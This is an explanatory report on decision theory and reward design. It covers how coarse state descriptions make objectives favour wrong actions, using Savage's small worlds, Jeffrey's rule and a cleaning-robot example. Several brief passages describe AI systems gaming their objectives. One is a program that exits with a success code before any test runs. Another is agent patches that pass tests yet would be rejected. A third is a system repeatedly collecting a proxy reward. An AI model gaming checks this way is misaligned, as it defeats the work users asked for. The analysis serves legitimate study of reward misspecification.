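# How a coarse description of states can make an AI objective recommend the wrong action

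## States, outcomes and objectives

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an objective is a rule that assigns numbers to possible outcomes so that a person or machine can choose the action with the best prospects. The list of outcomes almost always leaves out detail. A cleaning robot's objective might distinguish only "room clean" from "room not clean", although a room can be clean with a vase intact or with the vase broken and in the bin. The robot's designer would care about that difference. The action that looks best on the short list may not look best when the outcomes are described in more detail.

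### Actions, states and outcomes

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954) introduces it with the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must either use or waste a sixth, still unbroken, without knowing whether it is rotten.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
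|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

The rows are actions, the columns are states, which the cook neither controls nor knows, and each box holds an outcome. Savage identifies an action with its row, which is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

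To choose, the cook still needs a probability for each column and a utility for each box. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, on a scale where multiplying by a probability makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to build such a scale for someone who likes Amsterdam least as a holiday, Cardiff most and Bangkok in between. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4 and every decision stays the same.

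The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*), summed over the states *s*.

An action's expected utility is found by multiplying the utility in each box of its row by the probability of that box's column, then adding the results. The usual advice is to take the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supported this advice in the 1940s by proving that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The preferences must rank every pair of options, must not be circular, and must not depend on what two lotteries have in common. For any option ranked between two others, there must also be some mixture of those two that is equally preferred to it.

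### Partitions and cells

Savage defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Hardly any state in a decision table meets that standard. In his omelet example, the states "good" and "rotten" don't specify whether one rotten egg is enough to spoil a six-egg omelet. If the cook is unsure, Savage says the table should have four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question.

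A *fine state* specifies everything about a case that affects its *true utility*, which is the value the designer would assign to that case if asked. A *partition* assigns each fine state to exactly one *cell*. A cell is also called a coarse state, because a model that uses the partition does not distinguish between the fine states in it. A *refinement* splits one or more cells into smaller ones. The *specified objective* is the function the system receives. It assigns one number to each cell, or to each action in each cell.

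Savage's example is a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, which makes 4,096 fine-grained states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg can group these into two cells, "brown egg good" and "brown egg rotten", each covering 2,048 states, without being led to the wrong action.

Objectives for AI systems that write software have a similar two-cell structure, and the differences they ignore usually do matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a teaching example that returns 1.0 if a program passes all its tests within three seconds and 0.0 otherwise. A correct but slow program therefore shares a cell with one that fails every test. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trains coding agents on a similar pass-or-fail signal and acknowledges that unit tests cover only a small part of what the user intends. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct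 Code* (2026) points out that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong on inputs they do not try.

The state "tests pass" can include patches that maintainers value very differently. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 patches by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests. METR adjusted this figure for the reviewers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human patches that had already been merged. Some of the AI patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, so the figure is a poor guide to what they could have achieved with it.

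### From utilities to rewards

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, objectives take a slightly different form. The usual model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and action. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a reward function as assigning a number to each possible experience. The system tries to maximize the expected sum of these numbers, usually giving later ones less weight.

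Savage's table can hold a problem of this kind, because Savage treats a whole plan as a single action: "break it into the bowl, and if that ends in disaster have toast" would be one row. The outcome is then an entire history, and a utility function scores it once, at the end. A reward function scores it in instalments. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the instalments can stand in for the total. They need a utility that obeys

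u(*t*·*h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) u(*h*),

where *h* is a history, *t*·*h* is the same history with one more step *t* in front, r is the reward for that step, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern do not guarantee this, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth. Without discounting, it comes to this: flip a fair coin between two histories, and it must not matter which of the two gets an extra step in front. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, likewise find that rational preferences need an additivity condition before a plain sum of rewards can express them.

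A patient may benefit from one pill but be harmed by a second. If the state does not record whether the patient has already had a pill, the reward for both pills must be the same. With a fixed discount, no choice of rewards then makes the first pill worth taking and the second worth refusing. Splitting the state into "pill taken" and "pill not taken" solves the problem.

Adding 10 to every utility changes no decision, but adding 10 to the reward for every step gives the system an incentive to take more steps. Bowling and colleagues accordingly find that one may multiply a reward function by a positive number but may not add a constant to it.

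The word "state" also means different things in Savage's theory and in an MDP. Savage's cook cannot change the state of the egg. In an MDP, a state is a snapshot of the world at one moment, and the system's actions affect which state comes next, so a robot can influence which kind of clean room it ends up in.

### The party problem

*Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (Poh and Horvitz, 1993) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A host has to decide whether to hold a party on the patio or in the house. The first version of the problem has two kinds of weather.

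| | Rain (0.4) | Sunny (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Indoors | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Indoors scores 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.61 and outdoors scores 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.60, so the party should be indoors. The scores are close, and outdoors would score higher if the chance of rain were below about 0.39. Now the host splits rain into two equally likely states, downpour and drizzle, and assigns a value to each.

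| | Downpour (0.2) | Drizzle (0.2) | Sunny (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Indoors | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The advice has reversed, though the forecast is the same as before.

The first table's error is in the outdoor row. The two outdoor rain values, 0.00 and 0.10, average 0.05, but the host valued all rain as a downpour and entered 0.00. The indoor rain values, 0.72 and 0.62, average 0.67, which the first table already had. With 0.05 in the outdoor rain cell, the two-column table gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.62 for the patio and agrees with the three-column table without splitting the rain column. A coarse cell does no harm here as long as its number is the right average of the values it covers, and the general condition for agreement is based on the same idea.

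The right average depends on how likely each kind of rain is. If drizzle makes up a share *q* of the rain, outdoors scores 0.60 + 0.04*q* and indoors scores 0.63 − 0.04*q*, so outdoors scores higher only when *q* is above three eighths. These shares are the *within-cell mix*, the probabilities of the fine states inside a cell, given that the cell occurs and that the host took a certain action. A party does not affect the weather, so the mix is the same for both rows. The cleaning robot's action can change the mix, since a careful route and a reckless one can both end in "room clean" but have very different chances of breaking the vase.

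The reversal in this example requires that the host pictured a downpour when valuing "rain", which seems a fair guess about how people fill in such tables but does not follow from the mathematics. Poh and Horvitz put the zero of their scale at the worst outcome, which is "outdoors in rain" in the first table and "outdoors in a downpour" in the second. If the host had instead meant an even mixture of both kinds of rain and had measured everything else against that, moving the zero down to a downpour should also have raised the indoor values, to about 0.69 in rain and 0.59 in sun. The indoor party would then still have the higher expected value, 0.63 to 0.62. The stakes are also tiny, since the wrong choice loses only a hundredth of the difference in value between the best party and the worst. The example shows that splitting a state can reverse the advice, but not how often this happens or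 how much is lost when it does.

### Coarse cells, missing states and wrong weights

This report is about bad recommendations caused by cells that are too coarse. A recommendation can also be bad because the designer left possible states off the list, or drew all the right distinctions but gave them the wrong weights.

Wrong weights are the easiest error to distinguish from coarse cells. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic controller whose true reward depends on commute time and on acceleration, which affects carbon emissions. If the training reward includes both but gives acceleration too little weight, the controller will allow too much of it. Splitting states further would not help, because the objective already responds to acceleration and only its weight is wrong. But if a city monitors speeds only on highways, the cells are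 too coarse, because the objective gives the same score to any two evenings with identical highway traffic, however bad the jams on local streets.

Coarse cells are harder to distinguish from missing states. Savage derives a smaller world from a larger one by neglecting distinctions between states, which is different from leaving some states out. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate the difference with a trip to the cinema. Someone expects a film in French or German that is either a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If they realise that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, they split each of the four in two. If they realise that the film could be a drama, they have to add possibilities to a list that had looked complete. In reinforcement learning, *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019)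 similarly distinguishes methods that refine an existing state space from methods that admit states or actions the learner had not foreseen.

Steele and Stefánsson allow that both can happen at once. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the second kind of discovery is a case of the first. For example, someone who has never heard of short stories wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. On de Canson's view, this person's possibilities always included a catch-all, "something else", and learning about short stories splits it. The standing objection, which de Canson rejects, is that there is no principled way to assign a probability to a catch-all, because nobody knows what is in it.

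Whoever is right about belief, de Canson's picture fits objectives written as computer code. The textbook's test reward gives a number to every program, including programs its designer never imagined. If a submitted file ends the test run with a success code before any test starts, the function returns 1.0, the same as for a correct program, even if the designer never considered this case. The "tests pass" cell included the case from the start, so the designer's oversight shows up as a cell that is too coarse.

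## When a utility on coarse states gives the right ranking

The party table led to the right choice once its cell for outdoors and rain held the right average. The same is true for any set of actions and any partition of the states, and a little algebra gives the exact condition.

### An action's value, cell by cell

Suppose each fine state *f* has a true utility u(*f*), and action *a* leads to *f* with probability P(*f* | *a*). A fine state here describes how things turn out, including anything about the action itself that the designer cares about. The true value of *a* is

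V(*a*) = Σ P(*f* | *a*) × u(*f*), summed over the fine states *f*.

The probability of a fine state is the probability of its cell *c* times the fine state's share of that cell, P(*f* | *c*, *a*). These shares are the within-cell mix. Adding up the terms one cell at a time gives

V(*a*) = Σ P(*c* | *a*) × m(*c*, *a*), summed over the cells *c*,

where m(*c*, *a*) is the average true utility in cell *c* under the mix that *a* produces. This is the same total as before in a different order. The specified objective, however, has only one number U(*c*) for each cell. A system that knows the right probabilities for the cells will rank actions by

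S(*a*) = Σ P(*c* | *a*) × U(*c*),

and its error about action *a* is

S(*a*) − V(*a*) = Σ P(*c* | *a*) × [U(*c*) − m(*c*, *a*)].

If U(*c*) equals m(*c*, *a*) for every action that can lead to the cell, all the brackets are zero and the ranking is right. This happens when every fine state in a cell has the same true utility, as with Savage's dozen eggs, where only the brown one matters. It also happens when every action produces the same mix of fine states within a cell. If a robot were equally likely to break the vase however it cleaned, one number for "clean" would be enough, even if the designer cared a lot about the vase.

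An error that adds the same amount to every action's score doesn't change the ranking. For example, adding 10 to every utility raises every score by 10. But if U(*c*) is too high by 3 only for "clean", the error adds 3 × P(clean | *a*) to the score of each action *a*, which favors whichever action is most likely to end in a clean room.

Suppose action *a* is truly better than action *b*. The objective ranks *b* higher exactly when it overestimates *b* relative to *a* by more than the real difference in value, V(*a*) − V(*b*). Large errors therefore leave the ranking correct if they favor *a*, or if the true values of the two actions are far enough apart.

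### How much a wrong number can cost

Suppose U(*c*) is never off by more than *e*, for any cell and any action that can lead to it. The error about an action is a weighted average of errors no larger than *e*, so S(*a*) is always within *e* of V(*a*). Let *a*\* be the best action and *b* the one the system chooses. Then

V(*b*) ≥ S(*b*) − *e* ≥ S(*a*\*) − *e* ≥ V(*a*\*) − 2*e*.

The middle step holds because *b*, the chosen action, has the highest score. The chosen action is therefore within 2*e* of the best, and if the best action beats every other by more than 2*e*, the system will choose it. No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose two actions are both certain to lead to the same cell, with true averages of 0 and 2*e*, and U(*c*) is *e*. The actions then tie, and the system may choose the worse one.

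*e* is smallest when each cell's number is the midpoint between the highest and lowest averages that any action gives the cell. The loss is then at most the largest gap between those two averages in any cell. Suppose an undamaged clean room is worth 10 and a damaged one −50. Although these values are 60 apart, the averages range only from 6.4 to 7.6 if every available action damages between 4% and 6% of the rooms it cleans. Setting "clean" at 7 makes *e* 0.6, so the system can lose at most 1.2.

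To use this bound, a designer has to know the averages for every action the system might take, including any that nobody has thought of. Giving the system more actions can widen the gap but never narrow it. The bound also covers only a single choice, not sequential problems, where errors can build up from step to step.

### An illustration with a cleaning robot

In this invented example, a robot can scrub a room, blast it with a pressure washer or do nothing. Scrubbing cleans the room with probability 0.8 and, when it does, damages something with probability 0.05. Blasting cleans it with probability 0.95 and, when it does, damages something with probability 0.3.

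| | Clean, undamaged (10) | Clean, damaged (−50) | Dirty (0) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5.6 |
| Blast | 0.665 | 0.285 | 0.05 | −7.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The designer should want the robot to scrub. But suppose the objective has only two cells, "clean" and "dirty", with the numbers *x* and *y*. An action that cleans the room with probability *p* then scores

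S = *y* + *p*(*x* − *y*).

If *x* is greater than *y*, the score rises with *p* and blasting scores highest. If *x* is less than *y*, the score falls with *p* and doing nothing scores highest. If they are equal, all three actions tie. No choice of *x* and *y* makes scrubbing the unique best action, because its chance of a clean room, 0.8, lies between 0 for doing nothing and 0.95 for blasting. Its score is therefore always a weighted average of the other two, with 16/19 of the weight on blasting and 3/19 on doing nothing, and so cannot be higher than both.

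A careful designer can still make this mistake. The average value of a clean room after scrubbing is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so a designer who has only seen people scrub might well set "clean" at 7 and "dirty" at 0. Scrubbing then scores 5.6, which is its true value, but blasting scores 6.65, so the robot blasts the room. The average value of a clean room after blasting is −8, and setting "clean" at −8 would make the robot do nothing.

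The same test works for sequential problems. In an MDP, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and each policy has a profile of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps usually counting for less. A reward function separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones if it puts every acceptable policy at or above some threshold and every unacceptable one below it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that a single reward function can do this exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable profiles is also a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. The robot fails the equivalent test on its two cells, since 0.8 is a weighted average of 0 and 0.95.

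Miura also shows that several rewards, each with its own minimum, can work when a single reward fails. For the robot, the requirements could be at least a 0.7 chance of "clean" and at least a 0.1 chance of "dirty". Only scrubbing meets both, but it meets the second only because it sometimes leaves rooms dirty. If scrubbing improved until it cleaned 95% of rooms, it would no longer meet the second requirement.

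*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it is. If the state records only the robot's position, no reward function makes exactly those four policies optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal, so a robot that goes north in one square and east in the next would score as well as one that always goes north. Splitting each position into separate states by the direction of the last move should solve the problem, because the reward could then depend on whether the robot repeats that move.

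Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for deciding whether a suitable reward exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people want done, so the results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

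### Jeffrey's averaging rule

One well-known decision theory seems to rule out this kind of failure. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jeffrey drops Savage's division into actions, states and outcomes. Everything is a proposition, including "the robot scrubs" and "the room is clean", and every proposition that could be true has both a probability and a *desirability*. For any proposition *X* and any partition into cells *E*,

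des(*X*) = Σ P(*E* | *X*) × des(*X* & *E*), summed over the cells *E*.

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true.

The rule gives the same answer whichever partition one uses, a property called *partition invariance*. For scrubbing, the three fine states give 0.76 × 10 + 0.04 × (−50) + 0.20 × 0 = 5.6. The partition into "clean" and "dirty" gives 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6. Scrubbing leaves the room undamaged with probability 0.96, and those cases are worth about 7.92 on average, so the partition into "damaged" and "undamaged" gives 0.04 × (−50) + 0.96 × 7.92 ≈ 5.6.

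Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, shows why this works. If each cell *E* is divided into smaller cells *F*, we can average over the *F*s to find des(*X* & *E*), then average the results over the *E*s. Substituting the first sum into the second multiplies P(*E* | *X*) by P(*F* | *X* & *E*), which gives P(*E* & *F* | *X*). The two-stage calculation therefore equals a single sum over the smaller cells.

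In the 1960s, the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved under what conditions a person's preferences fit this rule, and the result is known as the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The preferences must rank all the propositions consistently and without sudden jumps. They must also satisfy an axiom called Averaging: if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" must rank between them. A further axiom, Impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted was there "because we need it", lets us test whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable by joining each to the same third proposition and comparing the results.

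Bolker's theorem also assumes that one can always split a proposition further. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the consequence with one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. In this framework no proposition has a value independent of beliefs. The robot's −50 for "clean and damaged" could likewise be an average over scratched tables and broken vases. It is the value of a fine state only if the designer doesn't care about the difference, or has already split the cell.

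This makes the framework well suited to studying refinement. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use it to model an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. "Divide the orange" looks like a simple compromise until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni require the value a person assigns to a coarse option to equal the value they expect it to have after they split it into finer options. This extends Jeffrey's rule to distinctions that nobody has drawn yet.

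A well-known weakness of the framework is that the same preferences can fit more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities, except when there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. Someone who sees only a designer's preferences may therefore be unable to tell how much of a preference for scrubbing comes from beliefs about damage and how much from dislike of it. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, replies that preferences alone are not enough to determine what a person believes, and gets a unique answer by adding conditions on the beliefs themselves.

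### Joyce's argument for partition invariance

Joyce also argues that every reasonable theory of rational choice must be partition invariant. According to Joyce, Savage's formula for expected utility is sure to be correct only if the outcomes are detailed enough to settle everything the person cares about. Nobody making a real decision has a table that detailed, so a usable theory must also work on coarse tables and give an action the same value there as on a finer one.

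One can instead keep a formula that depends on the partition and insist that people use it only with a suitable one. Joyce says David Lewis and Howard Sobel may be content with this for causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause. Joyce also favors a causal theory, but rewrites it so that any partition will do. Rachael Briggs raises a similar objection to Lara Buchak's theory of risk, that people who follow it lose a useful tool for simplifying their decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that this does not make them irrational.

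Joyce's argument seems right. If a coarse and a fine description of the same choice give different values, at least one of them is wrong. But partition invariance does not supply the numbers for the coarse table. To know that "the robot scrubs and the room is clean" is worth 7, someone must already have averaged over the damage or made a good guess.

### Why Jeffrey's rule does not rescue the robot

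Partition invariance means that an action has the same value under every partition. This is consistent with the cleaning example, where the partition into "clean" and "dirty" gives the wrong answer, because the specified objective does not follow Jeffrey's rule. When *X* is an action and *E* is a cell, the last term of Jeffrey's formula, des(*X* & *E*), is the value of the action and the cell together, which is m(*c*, *a*). Jeffrey's rule therefore gives a clean room the value 7 when the robot scrubs and −8 when it blasts, while the specified objective gives it the same value in both cases.

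Jeffrey's theory also gives a value to "the room is clean" on its own, found by applying the averaging rule to the actions that could have made it true. If the designer thinks the robot is equally likely to scrub or to blast, a clean room is the result of scrubbing with probability 0.46 and of blasting with probability 0.54, so "clean" is worth about −1.1. If the designer is sure that the robot will scrub, "clean" is worth 7. Schwarz makes the general point in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that "desirabilities are affected by probabilities", and here those include the probabilities of the robot's actions.

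The designer who wrote 7 for "clean" therefore had a valid Jeffrey value for that proposition. The mistake was using it to evaluate blasting, which requires the value of "the robot blasts and the room is clean".

### Giving utilities to actions and cells together

A designer can instead define the objective on actions and cells together, with U(*c*, *a*) equal to m(*c*, *a*). For a single choice this always gives the right ranking, because the formula for V(*a*) uses the same numbers. The party table worked this way, with separate values for rain outdoors and rain indoors. This is a good solution if there are only a few actions and the designer understands them all.

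The first drawback is the number of entries. Two cells and three actions need up to six numbers instead of two, which is manageable. But in an MDP with ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, ways to choose one action for each state. A reward for each pair of state and action would need only forty numbers, but the contents of a coarse cell can depend on everything the system did before reaching it, and the latest action may give little information about that.

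The second drawback is that every entry depends on a belief about the world. Suppose a new nozzle cuts the chance of damage from blasting to 5%. A clean room after blasting is now worth 7, and blasting becomes the best action, with a value of 6.65 against 5.6 for scrubbing. If the objective still assigns −8 to a clean room after blasting, the robot will keep scrubbing until somebody corrects the entry. Splitting "clean" into "undamaged" and "damaged" avoids this, because the new nozzle then changes only the probabilities and the values 10, −50 and 0 stay the same.

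Researchers who infer rewards from expert behavior have met the same difficulty. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a learned reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best behavior as the true reward, even when the effects of actions change. According to a theorem in *f-IRL* (2020), a reward must depend on the state alone to remain disentangled under every such change. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) explains that a reward for taking an action in a state may have the expected next state built into it, so it can fail in a new environment where the action leads somewhere else. The robot's −8 is out of date for the same reason. But a state-only reward is adequate only if the states record everything that matters, so these results support using finer states rather than assigning a single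 number to a coarse cell.

In a related result, Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the system will face may therefore be unable to write a reward function that is sure to work.

Including beliefs about what a state leads to in its reward can do more damage when a system acts repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a system with three states. The ordinary state has a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. To reach a goal state with a large reward, the system must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and after the goal it returns to the ordinary state. The best policy is to keep heading for the goal. Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state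 a twentieth of the goal's reward because it leads to the goal. If the goal's reward is large enough and the ordinary state takes long enough to leave, the system will stay in the intermediate state forever. It will receive the designer's small reward at every step, while its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

The belief in that example is about what comes after a state, whereas m(*c*, *a*) contains a belief about what is inside a cell, so the example is not an objection to using m(*c*, *a*) for a single choice. The danger arises when a system can repeatedly collect a number without getting the thing that made the number worth having. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their three-state example, but they expect the same problem in more complex environments where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat.

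Building the action into the outcome also causes trouble in Savage's own theory, which requires preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who likes lemonade better in hot weather is choosing a drink for the weekend. The outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", so the list of actions must include one that produces lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Outcomes such as "clean, by scrubbing" create similar oddities. For example, the list must include an action that counts as scrubbing in some states and blasting in others, even though the robot must choose before it knows which state it is in. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because it requires preferences only among propositions that the person thinks could be true.

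## Savage's problem of small worlds

Savage's theory assumes that a person knows for certain the value of each outcome, such as a six-egg omelet. Savage knew that this is rarely true, because the value of an omelet or a car depends on events that the decision table leaves out. In section 5.5 of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he asked when a simplified table is still good enough. He found an exact condition but admitted that he did not know how to check it.

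### Jones buys a car

In Savage's example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money and go without a car. On the simplest analysis, nothing is uncertain and Jones should pick whichever he would enjoy most. But a convertible is fragile, and Jones will think it worth the trouble only if he gets the long vacation he hopes for in a warm place. If someone in his family is about to fall ill and cause a financial emergency, he should keep the money. If prices are about to rise steeply, he would be glad to own almost anything durable. The outcome "convertible" is therefore itself a gamble, and Savage suspects that the same is true of anything one could list as an outcome. He calls an outcome that is not a gamble "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

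Taken literally, Savage's theory describes someone who makes a single decision about how to live, taking everything into account. Savage called this full problem the *grand world* and an isolated everyday decision a *small world*. He thought the theory could be realistic only if some small worlds reproduce the grand world in miniature.

Savage next offers Jones tickets in several lotteries, each of which pays nothing, the sedan, the convertible or a thousand dollars. The *small-world states* are cells of fine states, and each cell specifies which prize every ticket pays. The *small-world outcomes* are the prizes, and in the grand world each prize is an action with uncertain results. "The sedan", for example, assigns a utility to every fine state, high in some and low in others. (Savage concedes that a cash prize is really a chance to choose among many purchases, and treats it as the best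 of them.)

Accepting a ticket is then shorthand for a grand-world action. To work out what a ticket is worth in a fine state, Jones finds the cell that contains the state, sees which prize the ticket gives in that cell, and looks up what that prize is worth in that state. By definition, Jones prefers one ticket to another in the small world exactly when he prefers the first ticket's grand-world action to the second's, so the small-world ranking is always correct. The problem arises when someone tries to explain the ranking with probabilities and utilities.

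### Right utilities, wrong probabilities

Savage's central theorem applies to anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates. An observer who knew all of this person's preferences could explain them as maximizing expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. If Jones's preferences among tickets satisfy the postulates, Savage calls the small world a *pseudo-microcosm*. It is also a *microcosm* if the observer assigns each small-world event its grand-world probability and each prize a utility equal to its expected utility over all the fine states.

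Some of the postulates hold automatically because the small-world ranking comes from the grand world. For instance, preferences among tickets cannot be circular. Other postulates restrict the prizes. One requires Jones to rank any two prizes the same way in every cell where the choice of prize matters. A small world that separates warm years from cold ones would fail if Jones wanted the convertible in warm years and the sedan in cold ones. Another requires that if Jones would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, he feels the same whichever prize is at stake. Savage thought one could turn any small world into a pseudo-microcosm by enlarging it a little.

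He then proved, somewhat to his surprise, that the expected utilities of the prizes always work as utilities in a pseudo-microcosm. The probabilities are less reliable. Let *g* and *h* be two prizes, with *h* the better on average, and let P be the true probabilities. A ticket that pays *h* if the event *B* happens and *g* otherwise is worth

E(*g*) + E(*h* − *g* | *B*) × P(*B*),

where E is an average over all the fine states and E( · | *B*) is an average over those in *B*. An observer who gives each prize its expected utility, and gives *B* the probability Q(*B*), would calculate

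E(*g*) + E(*h* − *g*) × Q(*B*).

The two agree only if

Q(*B*) = E(*h* − *g* | *B*) × P(*B*) / E(*h* − *g*).

Q(*B*) equals the true probability P(*B*) if the advantage of *h* over *g* is as large in *B* as it is overall. If the advantage is twice as large in *B*, Q(*B*) is twice P(*B*).

Savage shows that this can happen with a square with sides of length 1. A fine state is a point (*x*, *y*) in the square, and all points are equally likely. A small-world state specifies only *x*, so it is a vertical line. The prizes are nothing and several multiples of a single prize *h*, whose value is positive everywhere but varies from point to point. This small world satisfies all the postulates, but Q differs from the true probability. The true density is 1 everywhere, while the density of Q at *x* is the average of *h* along the line at *x*, divided by the average of *h* over the whole square. Suppose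 *h* is worth *x* + 1/2. The left half of the square has a true probability of 1/2, but Q gives it 3/8 because the prize is worth less there.

### A car that is worth more in warm weather

The effect is easier to see in an invented example with two kinds of weather. Warm and cold weekends are equally likely, and the use of a car is worth 10 on a warm weekend and 2 on a cold one, or 6 on average. The possible prizes are nothing, 0.7 of the car's use, and all of it. The 0.7 share is worth 7 on a warm weekend and 1.4 on a cold one, or 4.2 on average.

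Savage's formula gives Q(warm) = 10 × 0.5 / 6 = 5/6. The last two columns of the table use the same values, 6 for the car and 4.2 for the share, and differ only in the probability.

| Ticket | True value | Using Q(warm) = 5/6 | Using P(warm) = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car in any weather | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The car if warm, nothing if cold | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| The 0.7 share in any weather | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
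| The car if cold, nothing if warm | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A sensible person prefers "the car if warm" to a sure 0.7 share, since 5 is more than 4.2. An observer who knows that the prizes have average values of 6 and 4.2 would conclude from such choices that this person thinks warm weather has a probability of 5/6. The observer would predict every choice correctly despite being wrong about the person's beliefs. If the observer then corrects the probability to 1/2, "the car if warm" is worth 3, and the sure share looks better at 4.2.

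The problem comes from valuing the car at 6, which is its average over both kinds of weather. This ticket wins the car only in warm weather, when the car is worth 10. In the terms of the previous section, "has the car" is a cell whose within-cell mix depends on which ticket the person took. Q assigns a probability that is too high, which offsets the utility that is too low, since 5/6 × 6 = 1/2 × 10.

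Savage's postulates require events of arbitrarily small probability, so two kinds of weather are too few to satisfy them. Adding a roulette wheel independent of the weather would supply such events without changing any number in the table.

### Utilities from the designer, probabilities from data

For the person buying tickets, the mismatch is harmless. People do not have to state a probability and a utility before they choose, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other. The errors still cancel when the person learns something new. Suppose a forecaster who is right 80% of the time predicts a warm weekend. The true probability of warm weather rises to 0.8, and the average value of the car rises to 8.4. Updating Q by Bayes's rule raises it from 5/6 to 20/21, and 20/21 × 8.4 = 8, the true value of "the car if warm" after the forecast.

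Often, an AI system's designer specifies the utilities, and the system estimates the probabilities from data. Suppose the designer gives the car a utility of 6, which is its correct average, and the weather records give warm weekends a probability of 1/2, which is also correct. The system will then choose the sure share over "the car if warm", and more data will not help, because it will only make the estimate of 1/2 more precise. Savage did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his formula. The Q inferred from a person's choices can account for the mismatch, but a system that takes its probabilities from the records cannot make that adjustment.

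A system that infers both the car's value and the probability of warm weather from a person's choices would get 6 and 5/6, and would predict that person's choices among these tickets perfectly. But an engineer might notice that 5/6 is a bad estimate of the weather and replace it with the measured frequency, which would make the system's advice worse. The 5/6 also doesn't work for other prizes. For example, a bicycle worth 3 in warm weather and 1.5 in cold would require Q(warm) to be 2/3. It is better to value the car separately in each kind of weather, at 10 in warm and 2 in cold, and use the true probability.

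### The condition Savage could not test

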